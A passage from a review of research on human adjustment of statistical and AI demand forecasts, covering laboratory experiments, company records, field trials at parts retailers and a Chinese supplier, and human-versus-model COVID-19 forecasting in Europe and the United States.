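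Real planners often receive information that is vaguer than a temperature reading, and some of it is false. In *The impact of information of unknown correctness on the judgmental forecasting process*, Remus, O'Connor and Griggs (1998) gave business students messages about where a changing series was heading. Correct messages made the students' forecasts more accurate, and forecasts made with false messages were no worse than those made with no message. *The impact of rumors on the judgmental forecasting process* (Remus, Griggs and O'Connor, 1995) reports an earlier experiment in which correct rumours also helped and false ones were no worse than rumours with no content.

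That is fairly encouraging because it suggests people soon work out which source to ignore. But in the second part of the 1998 study, the messages switched between true and false while the students were forecasting. Students who had received false messages at any time were less accurate near the turning point, though not in the long run. If planners behave the same way, a false rumour will make their forecasts worse mainly around the break, which is when, according to the common view, the company should rely on them most.

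In another experiment, which Feddersen summarises, Goodwin and colleagues gave people rumours that indicated only the direction in which sales would move and were right 62.5% of the time. People persistently acted on them. How much such a rumour is worth is easy to work out. Suppose that sales will move by 200 cases and that a false rumour means they go the other way. The expected move in the rumoured direction is

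$$0.625 \times 200 - 0.375 \times 200 = 50 \text{ cases}$$

A planner who adds 50 cases has a typical error of about 194, compared with 200 for one who ignores the rumour. A planner who adds the full 200 is exactly right five times in eight but wrong by 400 the other three, for a typical error of about 245. The rumour therefore helps only slightly, and acting on it in full is worse than ignoring it. Adding all 200 would beat ignoring the rumour if a false rumour meant no change, rather than a change of 200 in the opposite direction. A planner therefore also needs to know what tends to happen when the source is wrong.

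Promotions are a milder case, since everyone knows that they are coming and roughly what they do. De Baets and Harvey asked people to forecast series that included promotions. The participants' forecasts were too low for promotional periods and too high for normal ones, as though they had partly blended the two, and the size of these biases depended on how common promotions were. A crude statistical forecast that ignored promotions made people more accurate by reducing the random error in their forecasts, but left both biases in place. In a second experiment, a statistical forecast that took full account of promotions almost eliminated the biases and cut the random error by 20%, so including promotions in the model helped more than leaving people to adjust for them.

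People tend to move away from the right number even when it is in front of them. In the two experiments in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal told forecasters how much past promotions had raised sales on average. They also gave them details of little or unknown value, such as the result of the last promotion or reasons why the next one might go well. Staying near the average was safest, because the last promotion was only one case and the average may already have reflected reasons such as a celebrity in the advertisements. In both experiments, the extra details led people to forecast further from the average. Getting people to follow Kahneman and Tversky's advice to start from similar past cases therefore takes more than showing them the average.

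### Changing the software

If large adjustments for real events help and small ones mostly add error, forbidding the small ones should improve forecasts. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) tested this on people who were adjusting statistical forecasts for products with promotions. One group could not make small adjustments. A second could make any adjustment but was advised to adjust only for promotions, and a third had neither restrictions nor advice.

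Neither the ban nor the advice improved accuracy. The ban reduced unnecessary adjustments, but it also discouraged useful ones and encouraged adjustments that were too large. People often ignored the advice, and they liked it less than the ban. Feddersen reports that a milder restriction worked better in a 2000 experiment by Goodwin. When people had to explicitly request a change to a forecast, or give a reason for it, they made fewer harmful changes and still made the beneficial ones.

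Splitting the judgment into parts has also improved forecasts. In 1990 Edmundson built a program that had users identify the trend and the seasonal pattern before forecasting. According to Feddersen, their forecasts were significantly better than unstructured ones and about as good as those from statistical methods. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, cite earlier research in which breaking a forecasting problem into parts reduced errors by 35% in general. They study splitting a forecast into the current level of the series and its future change. After a break, a sales planner would first estimate what a normal week's sales now are, then how much next week will differ. The 35% covers decomposition of all kinds, so it is a poor guide to how much this split would help after a break.

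Feddersen's experiment tested whether people adjust a model's forecast more sensibly when they can see how the model reached it. The 230 participants in the final sample came from an online labour market, and Feddersen selected for people who worked, or hoped to work, in management or sales. Each reviewed two-week forecasts for three Walmart food products and earned a bonus for any improvement on the model. One version of the software showed only the forecast. A second also showed the parts that the model adds together: the general level of sales, the weekly and yearly patterns, and the effects of events such as holidays. A third let people change those parts.

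| | Share of forecasts adjusted | Average error, relative to the model's | Spread of relative error (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| Parts visible | 78% | 1.05 | 0.22 |
| Parts adjustable | 62% | 1.08 | 0.44 |

All three groups made the forecasts worse on average, and their average errors did not differ significantly. Seeing the parts of the forecast mainly prevented large errors. Letting people change those parts led to more large errors, because redrawing a weekly pattern changes many days at once. People were most satisfied with the version that gave no explanation.

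The experiment put participants at a disadvantage because they had no information that the model lacked and could earn a bonus by changing its forecasts. It also did not test a structural break. Feddersen had planned one, in which sales rose by 30% on Mondays and fell by 20% on Tuesdays for the last 16 weeks while the model stayed unchanged, but dropped it after people in a trial run found the task overwhelming.

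For one product, however, the model's forecast was plainly too low, and people improved it considerably. On average, adjustments helped only with products where the model was less accurate than simple exponential smoothing. People could tell that something was wrong with those forecasts, but a company could find most of these forecasts by running exponential smoothing alongside its main model and comparing the errors of the two.

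## Company forecasts: records of past adjustments and field trials

Planners at companies have advantages that most of the students in laboratory experiments lacked. They know their products, talk to the sales team and often hear about a promotion or a shortage before it affects sales. Some companies record the model's forecast, the final forecast after any adjustment, and actual sales for each product and period, so researchers can calculate how much each adjustment improved or worsened the forecast.

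### Four British companies

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a national retailer, an international food company, the subsidiary of a US drug company, and a manufacturer of own-label cleaning products. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on the meetings where managers approved adjustments. The drug company held 17 of these meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

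They report that the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts on average, but this figure must leave out the retailer. Its four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week and adjusted only about 8% of them. An earlier working paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), lists 66,068 forecasts, 84% of them from the retailer. The companies adjusted 19% of the total, while the three manufacturers adjusted 61%, 63% and 92% of theirs.

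At the manufacturers, adjustments lowered the mean absolute percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Larger adjustments improved accuracy more than smaller ones, and downward adjustments improved it much more than upward ones. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues add that smaller adjustments often made forecasts worse.

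More than a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments raised a forecast that was already higher than actual sales, making it less accurate. Guessing the direction at random would be wrong about half the time, so the planners knew something, but not much. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that avoiding half of these mistakes would have improved accuracy by 7 points, about twice the gain from all the adjustments combined. If the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the gain would have been over 20 points.

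Fildes and Goodwin acknowledge that a ban would still be a bad policy for most companies. A company that never raised a forecast would run short in every promotion that its model didn't know about. The 20 points also partly reflect the error measure, which penalises forecasts that are too high more heavily than those that are too low.

The better results for large adjustments fit the theory if planners make them in response to real events. Fildes and Goodwin think that planners need some courage to make a large adjustment, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so they make one only when they have a good reason. But large adjustments could also do better because small ones can't help much, even when they are right. If the model's forecast is 300 cases too high, a planner who takes off 30 removes only a tenth of the error. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence that planners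 who make large adjustments have information the model lacks.

Many of the small adjustments probably had no good reason. Some forecasters seemed to change a number just to show they were doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings tend to adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, then get tired and accept the rest with little scrutiny. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reason for every adjustment, but none of the four companies in the study did this effectively, so their records don't show whether an adjustment was made because of a strike or on a hunch.

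### The retailer's strange results

The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. But the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than likely sales. If the model forecast sales of 500 units, they might enter 550 so that the shops would rarely run out.

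When an upward adjustment is too large or in the wrong direction, the final forecast is above actual sales. The 83% therefore means that the retailer's raised forecasts covered demand about five times out of six. That would be a very poor record if the goal were to predict average sales, but a sensible one if it were to decide how much to stock.

The retailer's forecasters were not necessarily good at setting stock levels. They had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether their changes led to too much stock or too little. They also called their figures "forecasts", so a colleague could easily have mistaken them for estimates of likely sales. Asking the forecasters might not have cleared this up, because the 2006 working paper reports that those interviewed at all four companies said accuracy was one of their aims. Anyone who uses company records to judge human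 forecasters first has to find out what the forecasters were trying to predict.

### Why planners aim too high

For the manufacturers, Fildes and Goodwin think the most likely explanation is optimism. Planners tend to overestimate the effect of a promotion, and their colleagues in sales and marketing encourage this. Fildes and Goodwin also checked whether planners had simply expected the increase in sales too soon, and found no evidence of this.

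Incentives probably matter too, and they don't always push forecasts upward. The 2006 working paper cites a study of a large multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts. It also cites a US survey in which about 70% of respondents preferred to forecast too low.

At one car-parts retailer, the downward changes were the harmful ones, because managers faced pressure from store owners outside the company. Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole describe their study of the retailer in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. A model recommended which parts each store should stock, and a handful of managers could override it. Some stores belonged to the company and others to independent owners, who worried more about cash and suspected that the model was a ploy to sell them more parts. Only 7% of overrides for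 company stores were downward, compared with 37% for independent stores. The overrides for independent stores made stocking decisions worse, because managers often left out parts that would probably have sold.

A rule such as "trust downward changes" may therefore work at one company and fail at another. A better approach is to measure which way a particular group of planners tends to err. The company can then correct for it automatically, for example by cutting all upward adjustments by a quarter if past ones were too large by that much.

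### Do planners use information that the model lacks?

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, using a common method, to measure how much accuracy companies gained or lost through human adjustment. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products, though the results varied between datasets. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, while upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. These findings are the most serious challenge to the usual defence of human adjustment, which is that planners know about broken-leg cues such as a strike or a lost customer.

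Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that the forecasters effectively used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. The forecasters seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or of little use for predicting future sales. In a 2024 talk about the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, Fildes and Goodwin say that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt an adjustment.

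A planner who subtracts last week's error from the next forecast is making an intercept correction by hand. After a real structural break, that planner will appear to have understood the break. A record of successful adjustments after breaks therefore isn't enough to show that a company needs people to make them.

The results suggest that planners have some useful knowledge, since their adjustments improved forecasts for just over half of products and random adjustments would do worse. An adjustment improves a forecast only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the model's error. If the forecast is 100 cases too low, adding 150 reduces the error to 50, but adding 250 increases it to 150. Adjustments in random directions would therefore help less than half the time, and over many weeks they would make forecasts less accurate on average for most products. The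 planners' improvement is still small for the time they spent in meetings.

A few valuable adjustments could also be hidden among many useless ones. If planners make 5 adjustments for real events and 95 on hunches, a study of all 100 will show little sign of special knowledge. The broken-leg explanation would then be right, but only for the 5. A company that lets its planners change whatever they like would still have a problem, because it gets the 95 hunches along with the 5 useful adjustments.

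In the reanalysis, a procedure for removing bias from the adjusted forecasts made them more accurate. The procedure may work less well once planners know about it, because they might make bigger adjustments to cancel out the correction or put less effort into forecasts they expect a computer to change.

### Promotions

Promotions are a good test of the broken-leg explanation because planners know about them in advance and many models don't include them. In *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions* (2012), Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues studied 169 products from a manufacturer of household goods. Their data ran from October 2008 to July 2011 and contained 18,096 usable weekly forecasts, 8% of them for weeks with a promotion. The manufacturer's model used only past sales.

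In promotion weeks, the model's forecasts were typically about 30% below actual sales. The planners knew this would happen and raised the forecasts, but the final ones were typically about 16% too high. This reduced the bias, but the final forecasts were less accurate than the model's because the adjustments varied so much in quality.

A few very large adjustments caused most of the loss in accuracy. Upward adjustments for promotions improved accuracy on average as long as they were smaller than about three times the standard deviation of the product's sales. Larger ones made it worse, and some were close to ten times the standard deviation. This qualifies the finding from the four British companies that larger adjustments were better on average than small ones.

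Trapero and colleagues then built a simple model that knew when promotions took place. In outline, it was

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_0P_t + b_1P_{t-1} + \dots + e_t$$

where $y_t$ is sales in week $t$, $\ell_{t-1}$ is the level of sales that exponential smoothing estimates from earlier weeks, and $P_t$ is 1 in a promotion week and 0 otherwise. The coefficients $b_0$, $b_1$ and so on measure how much a promotion changes sales in its first week and afterwards, and $e_t$ is noise. The model knew nothing about the size of the discount or the advertising. The table compares the forecasts on data that Trapero and colleagues had set aside for testing. For each product they took the median percentage error, and then averaged these across products.

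| | Promotion weeks | Other weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.7% | 27.6% |
| Planners' final forecasts | 50.7% | 26.9% |
| Model with promotion dates | 43.1% | 26.9% |

The planners did slightly better than the original model in ordinary weeks. Trapero and colleagues plausibly suggest that the planners may have corrected forecasts inflated by a recent promotion. Suppose that sales are normally 1,000 cases and rise to 1,300 in a promotion. Exponential smoothing that moves the forecast 30% of the way towards the latest figure predicts 1,090 for the following week. A planner who knows that the promotion is over can take off the extra 90. The model with promotion dates also includes this information, and its typical error in ordinary weeks was the same as the planners'.

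The planners still had information about promotions that wasn't in the new model. Trapero and colleagues tested this by predicting actual sales from a weighted combination of the planners' forecast and the new model's. The best weight on the planners' forecast would be zero if they had nothing to add, but it was significantly different from zero (p < 0.01). A combination that allowed for the size of the planners' adjustments had the lowest error. This is probably the best evidence from company records that planners have useful information. But the company would have made better use of that information by combining the two forecasts than by treating the planners' forecast as final.

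Planners can sometimes put what they know into the model instead of adjusting its forecasts. Sroginis (2021), in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, studied a British retailer where planners could add special events to the model as variables. They were able to identify important events, but did so inconsistently and added far more than they should have, so the method was less effective than Sroginis had expected. People apparently include too many exceptions when building a model, just as they see too many in a sales graph.

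### Planners and machine learning

The older studies mostly involved simple models that used only past sales, so adjustments might be less useful when the model is better. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (2022), by Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, examined 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European grocer in 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day. Planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy on average. Planners made large increases more often than large decreases, but the increases were often inaccurate, as in the older studies.

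*Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked, reports that the planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and that half of these changes were improvements. The planners tended to adjust for weather and discounts the system had already accounted for, which is the double counting that Feddersen warns about. Hoberg says that when planners know about something the system can't see, such as a local event or a competitor's actions, their chance of improving the forecast can rise above 70%. This fits the broken-leg explanation well, but the study's extra variables described products, weather and holidays, not the planners' reasons, so the figure is weaker evidence than it first appears.

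People also respond differently to a model when it is called AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Users generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, and they made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved. But they reacted more strongly to errors from an AI system than from a traditional model that performed equally well. McKinley and colleagues think this is because people expect more from AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

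Reacting more strongly to the model's errors would help forecasters after a structural break, since laboratory subjects tend to react too little to large and obvious changes, but it would do harm after a one-off outlier. The system's name doesn't help forecasters tell a break from an outlier, so a company that relabels its forecasting software "AI" may get larger adjustments but not better ones.

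### Trials that assigned the power to override

Company records are much less useful for measuring how adjustments affect profit than how they affect accuracy. Researchers can compare a model's forecast with actual sales even if the company didn't use the forecast, but they can't observe the profit the company would have made by following it. To measure the effect on profit, a company has to let people change the decisions for some products and not for others.

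Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, ran a field trial at a car-parts retailer where merchants could override an automated tool's decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Merchants did better than the tool for products whose sales were still growing, but worse for products with mature or declining sales.

A later trial at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele report that profits were 4.92% higher when merchants could change the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm than when everything was automatic. The merchants changed only the demand estimate, and the algorithm still set stock levels. This may be a better division of labour, because merchants may know that demand for a part is about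 to rise but not how best to balance the cost of extra stock against the risk of running out. But these were separate trials, so something else could explain the difference in results.

The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele shows that the gains in the trial, which covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, came from the 521 growing products. For these, the mean squared error, scaled for the number of stores, was 5.98 with automation and 2.35 with the merchants' changes. For the other 16,955 products it was 2.26 and 2.25, so the merchants made practically no difference to accuracy.

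The appendix also tests whether the merchants were simply correcting a bias, which software could do. Let $\varepsilon$ be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus true demand, and let $\eta$ be the merchant's change. The variance of the error after the change is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon+\eta) = \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$$

The merchant's changes add variance, which is the middle term. They reduce the total variance only if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, which makes the last term negative. In the trial, $\mathrm{Var}(\eta)$ was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the changes reduced the variance by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,768. The average change was only 0.32, so the merchants corrected hardly any overall bias and improved the forecasts by choosing well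 which ones to raise and which to lower.

Based on these numbers, the company should have kept about 87% of each change. This is the best fraction in the weighting formula, calculated as the slope of the model's shortfall on the merchant's change (2,065/2,361). The merchants' changes were therefore nearly the right size, which is much stronger evidence of useful private information than Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found in the six earlier datasets. However, a better model of growing products might have captured some of the information that the merchants had and this algorithm lacked.

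*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a third trial, with a large consumer-goods company that supplies an online retailer in China. The researchers randomly assigned 1,888 products to three versions of a six-step forecasting process. A machine-learning system handled all six steps for 873 products. Forecasters could make changes at the two main steps for 746 products and at all six for 269. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience in online retail and could see promotions, warehouse data and other company information.

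The table shows the average error as a share of actual demand, for forecasts two weeks and 13 weeks ahead. New products were those launched less than six months earlier.

| | New, 2 weeks | New, 13 weeks | Established, 2 weeks | Established, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human changes | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Changes at two steps | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.35 |
| Changes at all six steps | 1.99 | 2.23 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

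For new products, human changes at all six steps roughly doubled the forecast error. For established products, they halved the error 13 weeks ahead but made no significant difference two weeks ahead. Human changes at only two steps worked best for the two-week forecasts.

### Why the results differ

The trials' results for new products seem to conflict. Merchants improved the forecasts for car parts in their growth stage, whereas the forecasters in China made those for new consumer goods much worse. One likely reason is that the products were new in different ways. A product in its growth stage already has some sales, and a merchant may understand why they are rising before the algorithm has caught up. Nobody knows much about a newly launched consumer product, and a forecaster who can change its forecast at six steps can add a bad guess at each one. When forecasters could make changes at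 only two steps, the forecasts for new products were not significantly different from the fully automatic ones.

The models also used different information. The system in China received the retailer's own indications of demand and the promotion schedule, so the forecasters had fewer obvious things to add. Adjustments generally help more when the model lacks relevant information, so results from one company are a poor guide to another with better software.

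Choi and her colleagues found that managers at a car-parts retailer were more likely to override the model for new parts and for parts with volatile demand, and that these overrides improved stocking decisions. However, the overall figures in FM magazine are much less favorable to the managers. Out of every 100 decisions in the product category studied, managers overrode the model in about 48, and 38 of those overrides were probably mistakes. They left the other 52 decisions alone, including about 10 that they should have changed. They therefore overrode about half of the decisions that needed it (10 of 20) and about half of those that didn't (38 of 80).

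This is consistent with the finding that managers helped with volatile products, because they were only slightly more likely to intervene where they could help and also intervened almost everywhere else. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, and about 6% higher for a part with volatile demand than for one with stable demand.

Revilla and colleagues concluded that people do worse when uncertainty is high, but they measured uncertainty by how recently a product had been launched, not by how much its sales fluctuated. Their finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict that of Choi and her colleagues. An old product can have volatile sales because of competitors or shortages that an experienced manager understands. When the volatility is pure chance, experience can't help predict it, and the laboratory experiments suggest that people will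 see patterns in it anyway.

Longer horizons favour people because a forecaster can know about a planned price change or a new distribution centre long before it affects any data. This fits the result for established products in China. The four British companies' records covered only forecasts for the next week or month, where a model has the greatest advantage, so they may understate how much planners can help with orders that must be placed months ahead.

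### More accurate forecasts can earn less

Most of these studies measure accuracy, but companies care more about profit, and a more accurate forecast can be less profitable because forecasting too low and forecasting too high have different costs. Suppose that the soft-drinks distributor loses $10 of profit on every case that it could have sold but didn't have, and $2 on every case left over. It then makes the most profit by stocking enough to cover demand in 10/(10 + 2), or 83%, of weeks. Stocking only the forecast average would cover demand in about half of them. A planner who raises every forecast may therefore be increasing profit while making the forecasts less accurate. It is better to keep the forecast as the best estimate of demand and add the extra stock separately, because other people may use the same forecast to plan staffing or budgets.

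A second reason is that averages treat every product alike, but a few products usually earn most of the money. In the later spare-parts trial, the top tenth of products by gross margin earned about 62% of the total. The top two tenths accounted for about 97% of the merchants' net effect on profit, while in three of the lower-margin groups their changes reduced profit. Among established products, the merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of those with high margins and 79% of those with low margins, so they seem to have made better changes, not just more of them, when more money was at stake. The chain could probably have kept nearly all of the gain by letting them change forecasts for only the most valuable fifth of its products.

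Accurate forecasts can also gradually shrink a business. Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, studied more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months at a bakery company that introduced an AI system during that time. Staff quickly came to rely on the system, and errors fell. Errors were larger when people overrode it. But the system was designed to reduce error, and therefore overproduction, and over time both its forecasts and the company's sales fell.

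Suppose a bakery forecasts demand for 95 loaves and bakes 95, but customers want 100. It sells 95, and the records show a perfect forecast. A model trained on those records will treat 95 as the level of demand. If it forecasts 92 the next week and the bakery makes 92, the forecast will look perfect again, because nobody records the customers who found the shelves empty. Staff who kept baking 100 loaves would look worse on paper, though the bakery might earn more and they would find out how many loaves customers wanted.

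The bakery also shows why breaks can be hard to detect, since a model's own forecasts can cause a lasting fall in sales that may look like a change in what customers want. A person in the shop who sees the shelves empty by noon would realize that customers still want to buy, but a program that monitors only sales and forecast errors would find nothing wrong.

### Which of these studies observed real breaks?

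Very few of these studies separated structural breaks from ordinary business, and some removed the clearest examples of breaks. The 2006 working paper left out cases where the model's forecast or the final forecast was zero, because the researchers thought many of these products had been withdrawn from the market. It also left out products without a continuous history. Trapero and colleagues removed zeros too, to calculate percentage errors. These decisions were reasonable, but a withdrawal is the kind of lasting change that planners know about and that models don't take into account.

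| Study | Main changes in the data |
|---|---|
| Fildes and Goodwin | Promotions, price changes and routine noise |
| Trapero and colleagues | Promotions |
| Khosrowabadi and colleagues | Discounts, weather and holidays in 2019 |
| McKinley and colleagues | A switch to a new forecasting system |
| Fahse and Schmitt | The introduction of an AI system, followed by falling sales |
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Products growing, maturing and declining |
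| Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele | Growing and established products |
| Revilla and colleagues | New products, and the start of the pandemic |

Of the cases that researchers examined separately, the growing products in the two spare-parts trials are the closest to a structural break. Their sales were changing in a lasting way, and in both trials people did better than the automated system. But growth is usually gradual and expected, so someone who is good at spotting which car parts will sell better next year may be no help when a factory closes or a customer leaves without warning.

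The trial in China did run into a sudden break. It lasted 50 weeks and ended in April 2020, during the pandemic, and Revilla and colleagues analysed only the last week's results. Without human changes, the forecasts 13 weeks ahead were worse for established products than for new ones, which is odd because established products have much more data and should normally be easier to predict. The pandemic could explain this if it made long sales histories misleading, and it could also explain why the forecasters helped so much with established products. But Revilla and colleagues did not compare that week with an earlier one, so the forecasters may have been just as helpful before the pandemic.

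## Human and model forecasts in the pandemic and in recessions

COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis clearly broke patterns that forecasters had relied on, so they test the common view better than promotions or car parts do. Both also left a public record of what people and models predicted at the time. During the pandemic, research groups in the United States and Europe ran "forecast hubs" that collected predictions from many teams every week. A few teams submitted pooled human predictions instead of a model's output.

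### How the hubs scored forecasts

The hubs asked for ranges as well as a single best guess. A team might forecast 1,000 new cases, with a 50% chance of between 900 and 1,100 and a 90% chance of between 800 and 1,200. The weighted interval score measures the quality of such forecasts, and lower is better. It penalises wide ranges and outcomes that fall above or below them.

Take a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$. If the outcome falls outside by a distance $d$ (zero if it falls inside), the range scores

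$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

The full score combines $K$ ranges with the miss of the middle forecast $m$, where $y$ is the outcome:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

With the weights $\alpha_k/2$, a range that misses the outcome adds the distance of the miss to the penalty, and each unit of width adds 0.25 points for a 50% range and 0.05 for a 90% range. The table scores two invented forecasts, both centered on 1,000 cases.

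| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% range | 900–1,100 | 800–1,200 |
| 90% range | 800–1,200 | 500–1,500 |
| Score if 1,020 cases occur | 32 | 64 |
| Score if 1,400 cases occur | 308 | 220 |

Confident forecasts score well when they are nearly right and very poorly when they are badly wrong. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Researchers usually divide a forecaster's average score by that of a reference forecast, so a result below 1 means the forecaster beat the reference.

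### Germany and Poland

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, ran the most direct comparison. For 21 weeks from October 2020, volunteers used a web page to set the middle and width of their forecasts of national cases and deaths. The study compared these forecasts with an ensemble that took the median of the other teams' models, about five on average.

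Bosse and colleagues also submitted two models of their own. The first, a renewal model, estimates how many people each infected person infects and assumes this number will stay the same. The second predicts deaths from earlier cases, allowing for the delay between them. The table gives scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, relative to the ensemble.

| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd of people | 0.89 | 1.26 |
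| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Deaths predicted from cases | – | 1.22 |

The crowd was 11% better than the ensemble on cases and 26% worse on deaths. This may be partly because deaths follow cases by some weeks. Much of the information about deaths in the next fortnight is already in the data, and a formula can estimate the delay better than a person can. Cases depend more on things that aren't in any data yet, such as a new government policy.

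The German lockdown of November 2020 is the clearest example. The government announced partial restrictions on 2 November, and Germany tightened its testing criteria on 11 November. Suppose cases have been growing by 30% a week and now stand at 100,000. A model that extrapolates this growth forecasts 169,000 cases in two weeks. If the lockdown holds cases at 100,000, that forecast is 69% too high.

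All the methods missed the peak and predicted far too many cases. Afterwards the crowd adapted fastest and the ensemble slowest, and the crowd was also the quickest in Poland. Bosse and colleagues think the forecasters may have known about the lockdown and the new testing rules. That would fit the broken-leg explanation, but people who knew about the lockdown from the day it was announced still didn't predict when cases would turn.

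The crowd did worse with turning points in deaths. The ensemble captured the December peak in Polish deaths quite well, but the crowd did not. In early January, every method forecast a fall in German deaths two to three weeks too soon. When the fall didn't come, the crowd overcorrected and forecast too many deaths in the following weeks, while the ensemble captured the decline at the end of the month.

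People were also very overconfident. Two weeks ahead, their 50% ranges for cases contained the outcome 36% of the time and their 90% ranges 55% of the time. Four weeks ahead, the figures were 5% and 38%. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the two-week ranges should have been 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide. The crowd still beat the ensemble on cases because its middle forecasts were good. Bosse and colleagues suggest widening such ranges automatically, which would correct the overconfidence without changing the middle forecasts.

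The crowd had only 32 people, and most of them submitted forecasts just once. A median of six people forecast each target, and the only two who forecast every week had co-written the study. Most of the recruits came from a centre for disease modelling in London, and more than half of the participants called themselves experts. The result is therefore evidence about a handful of people who mostly knew epidemics well, and much weaker evidence about what an ordinary manager would add to a model.

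### Britain and the United States

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues repeated the exercise in Britain the next summer with a bigger crowd. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (2024) describes a public tournament with small cash prizes that ran for 13 weeks from May 2021. It attracted 90 participants, with a median of 17 taking part each week, though study authors still made 22% of the forecasts.

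Participants could forecast cases and deaths directly. They could also forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and let a model convert it into cases and deaths. The table shows scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, relative to the European hub's ensemble. It gives each score on the ordinary scale and on a logarithmic one, which measures misses in proportion to the outcome. Forecasting 200,000 cases when 100,000 occur counts ten times as much as forecasting 20,000 when 10,000 occur on the ordinary scale, but the same on the logarithmic scale.

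| | Cases, ordinary | Cases, logarithmic | Deaths, ordinary | Deaths, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human forecasts combined | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Direct forecasts | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Through the reproduction number | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |

The same forecasts from the combined crowd scored worse than the ensemble's on the ordinary scale but better on the logarithmic scale. The ensemble tended to predict fewer cases than the people did. That helped it on the ordinary scale, where the average depends mostly on the weeks around the July peak, when everyone forecast too many cases. It hurt the ensemble on the logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to June and early July, when cases rose faster than anyone expected.

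The forecasts made on 19 July for the end of the month had the largest effect on the ordinary scores. Cases had peaked two days earlier, but the government lifted the last restrictions on the 19th, so it would have been natural to expect a rise. As with the German lockdown, forecasters knew about the event but not what would happen next.

The link between cases and deaths was also changing as vaccination spread and infections shifted towards younger people. After cases peaked, all the methods predicted that deaths would fall, but deaths kept rising slowly. People were no better than the models at detecting this change in the relationship.

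Company forecasters seemed to help most at long horizons, but in Britain human forecasters helped least at those horizons. Four weeks ahead, the ensemble beat every version of the human case forecasts, by 2–6% on the logarithmic scale and 21–30% on the ordinary scale. Nobody had the kind of advance information about the epidemic that planners often have about their own company.

When people forecast the reproduction number instead of forecasting cases and deaths directly, the error was about the same for cases but roughly doubled for deaths. Participants could preview the cases their number implied but not the deaths, and they couldn't change the model's assumption about what share of cases would end in death. People who adjust a model's inputs evidently need to see how its outputs change.

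The comparison makes the crowd and the ensemble look more alike than they were, because the hub's ensemble included the crowd's combined forecast as one of its nine or ten members.

In the United States, *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) compared forecasts from nearly 400 participants on two established forecasting websites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, with those of 46 models. The participants made their forecasts in six monthly rounds from January to June 2021. Individual people did slightly worse than individual models, but the combined crowd forecasts were about as good as the combined model forecasts. Adding the human forecasts to the models' improved predictions of cases but generally not of deaths.

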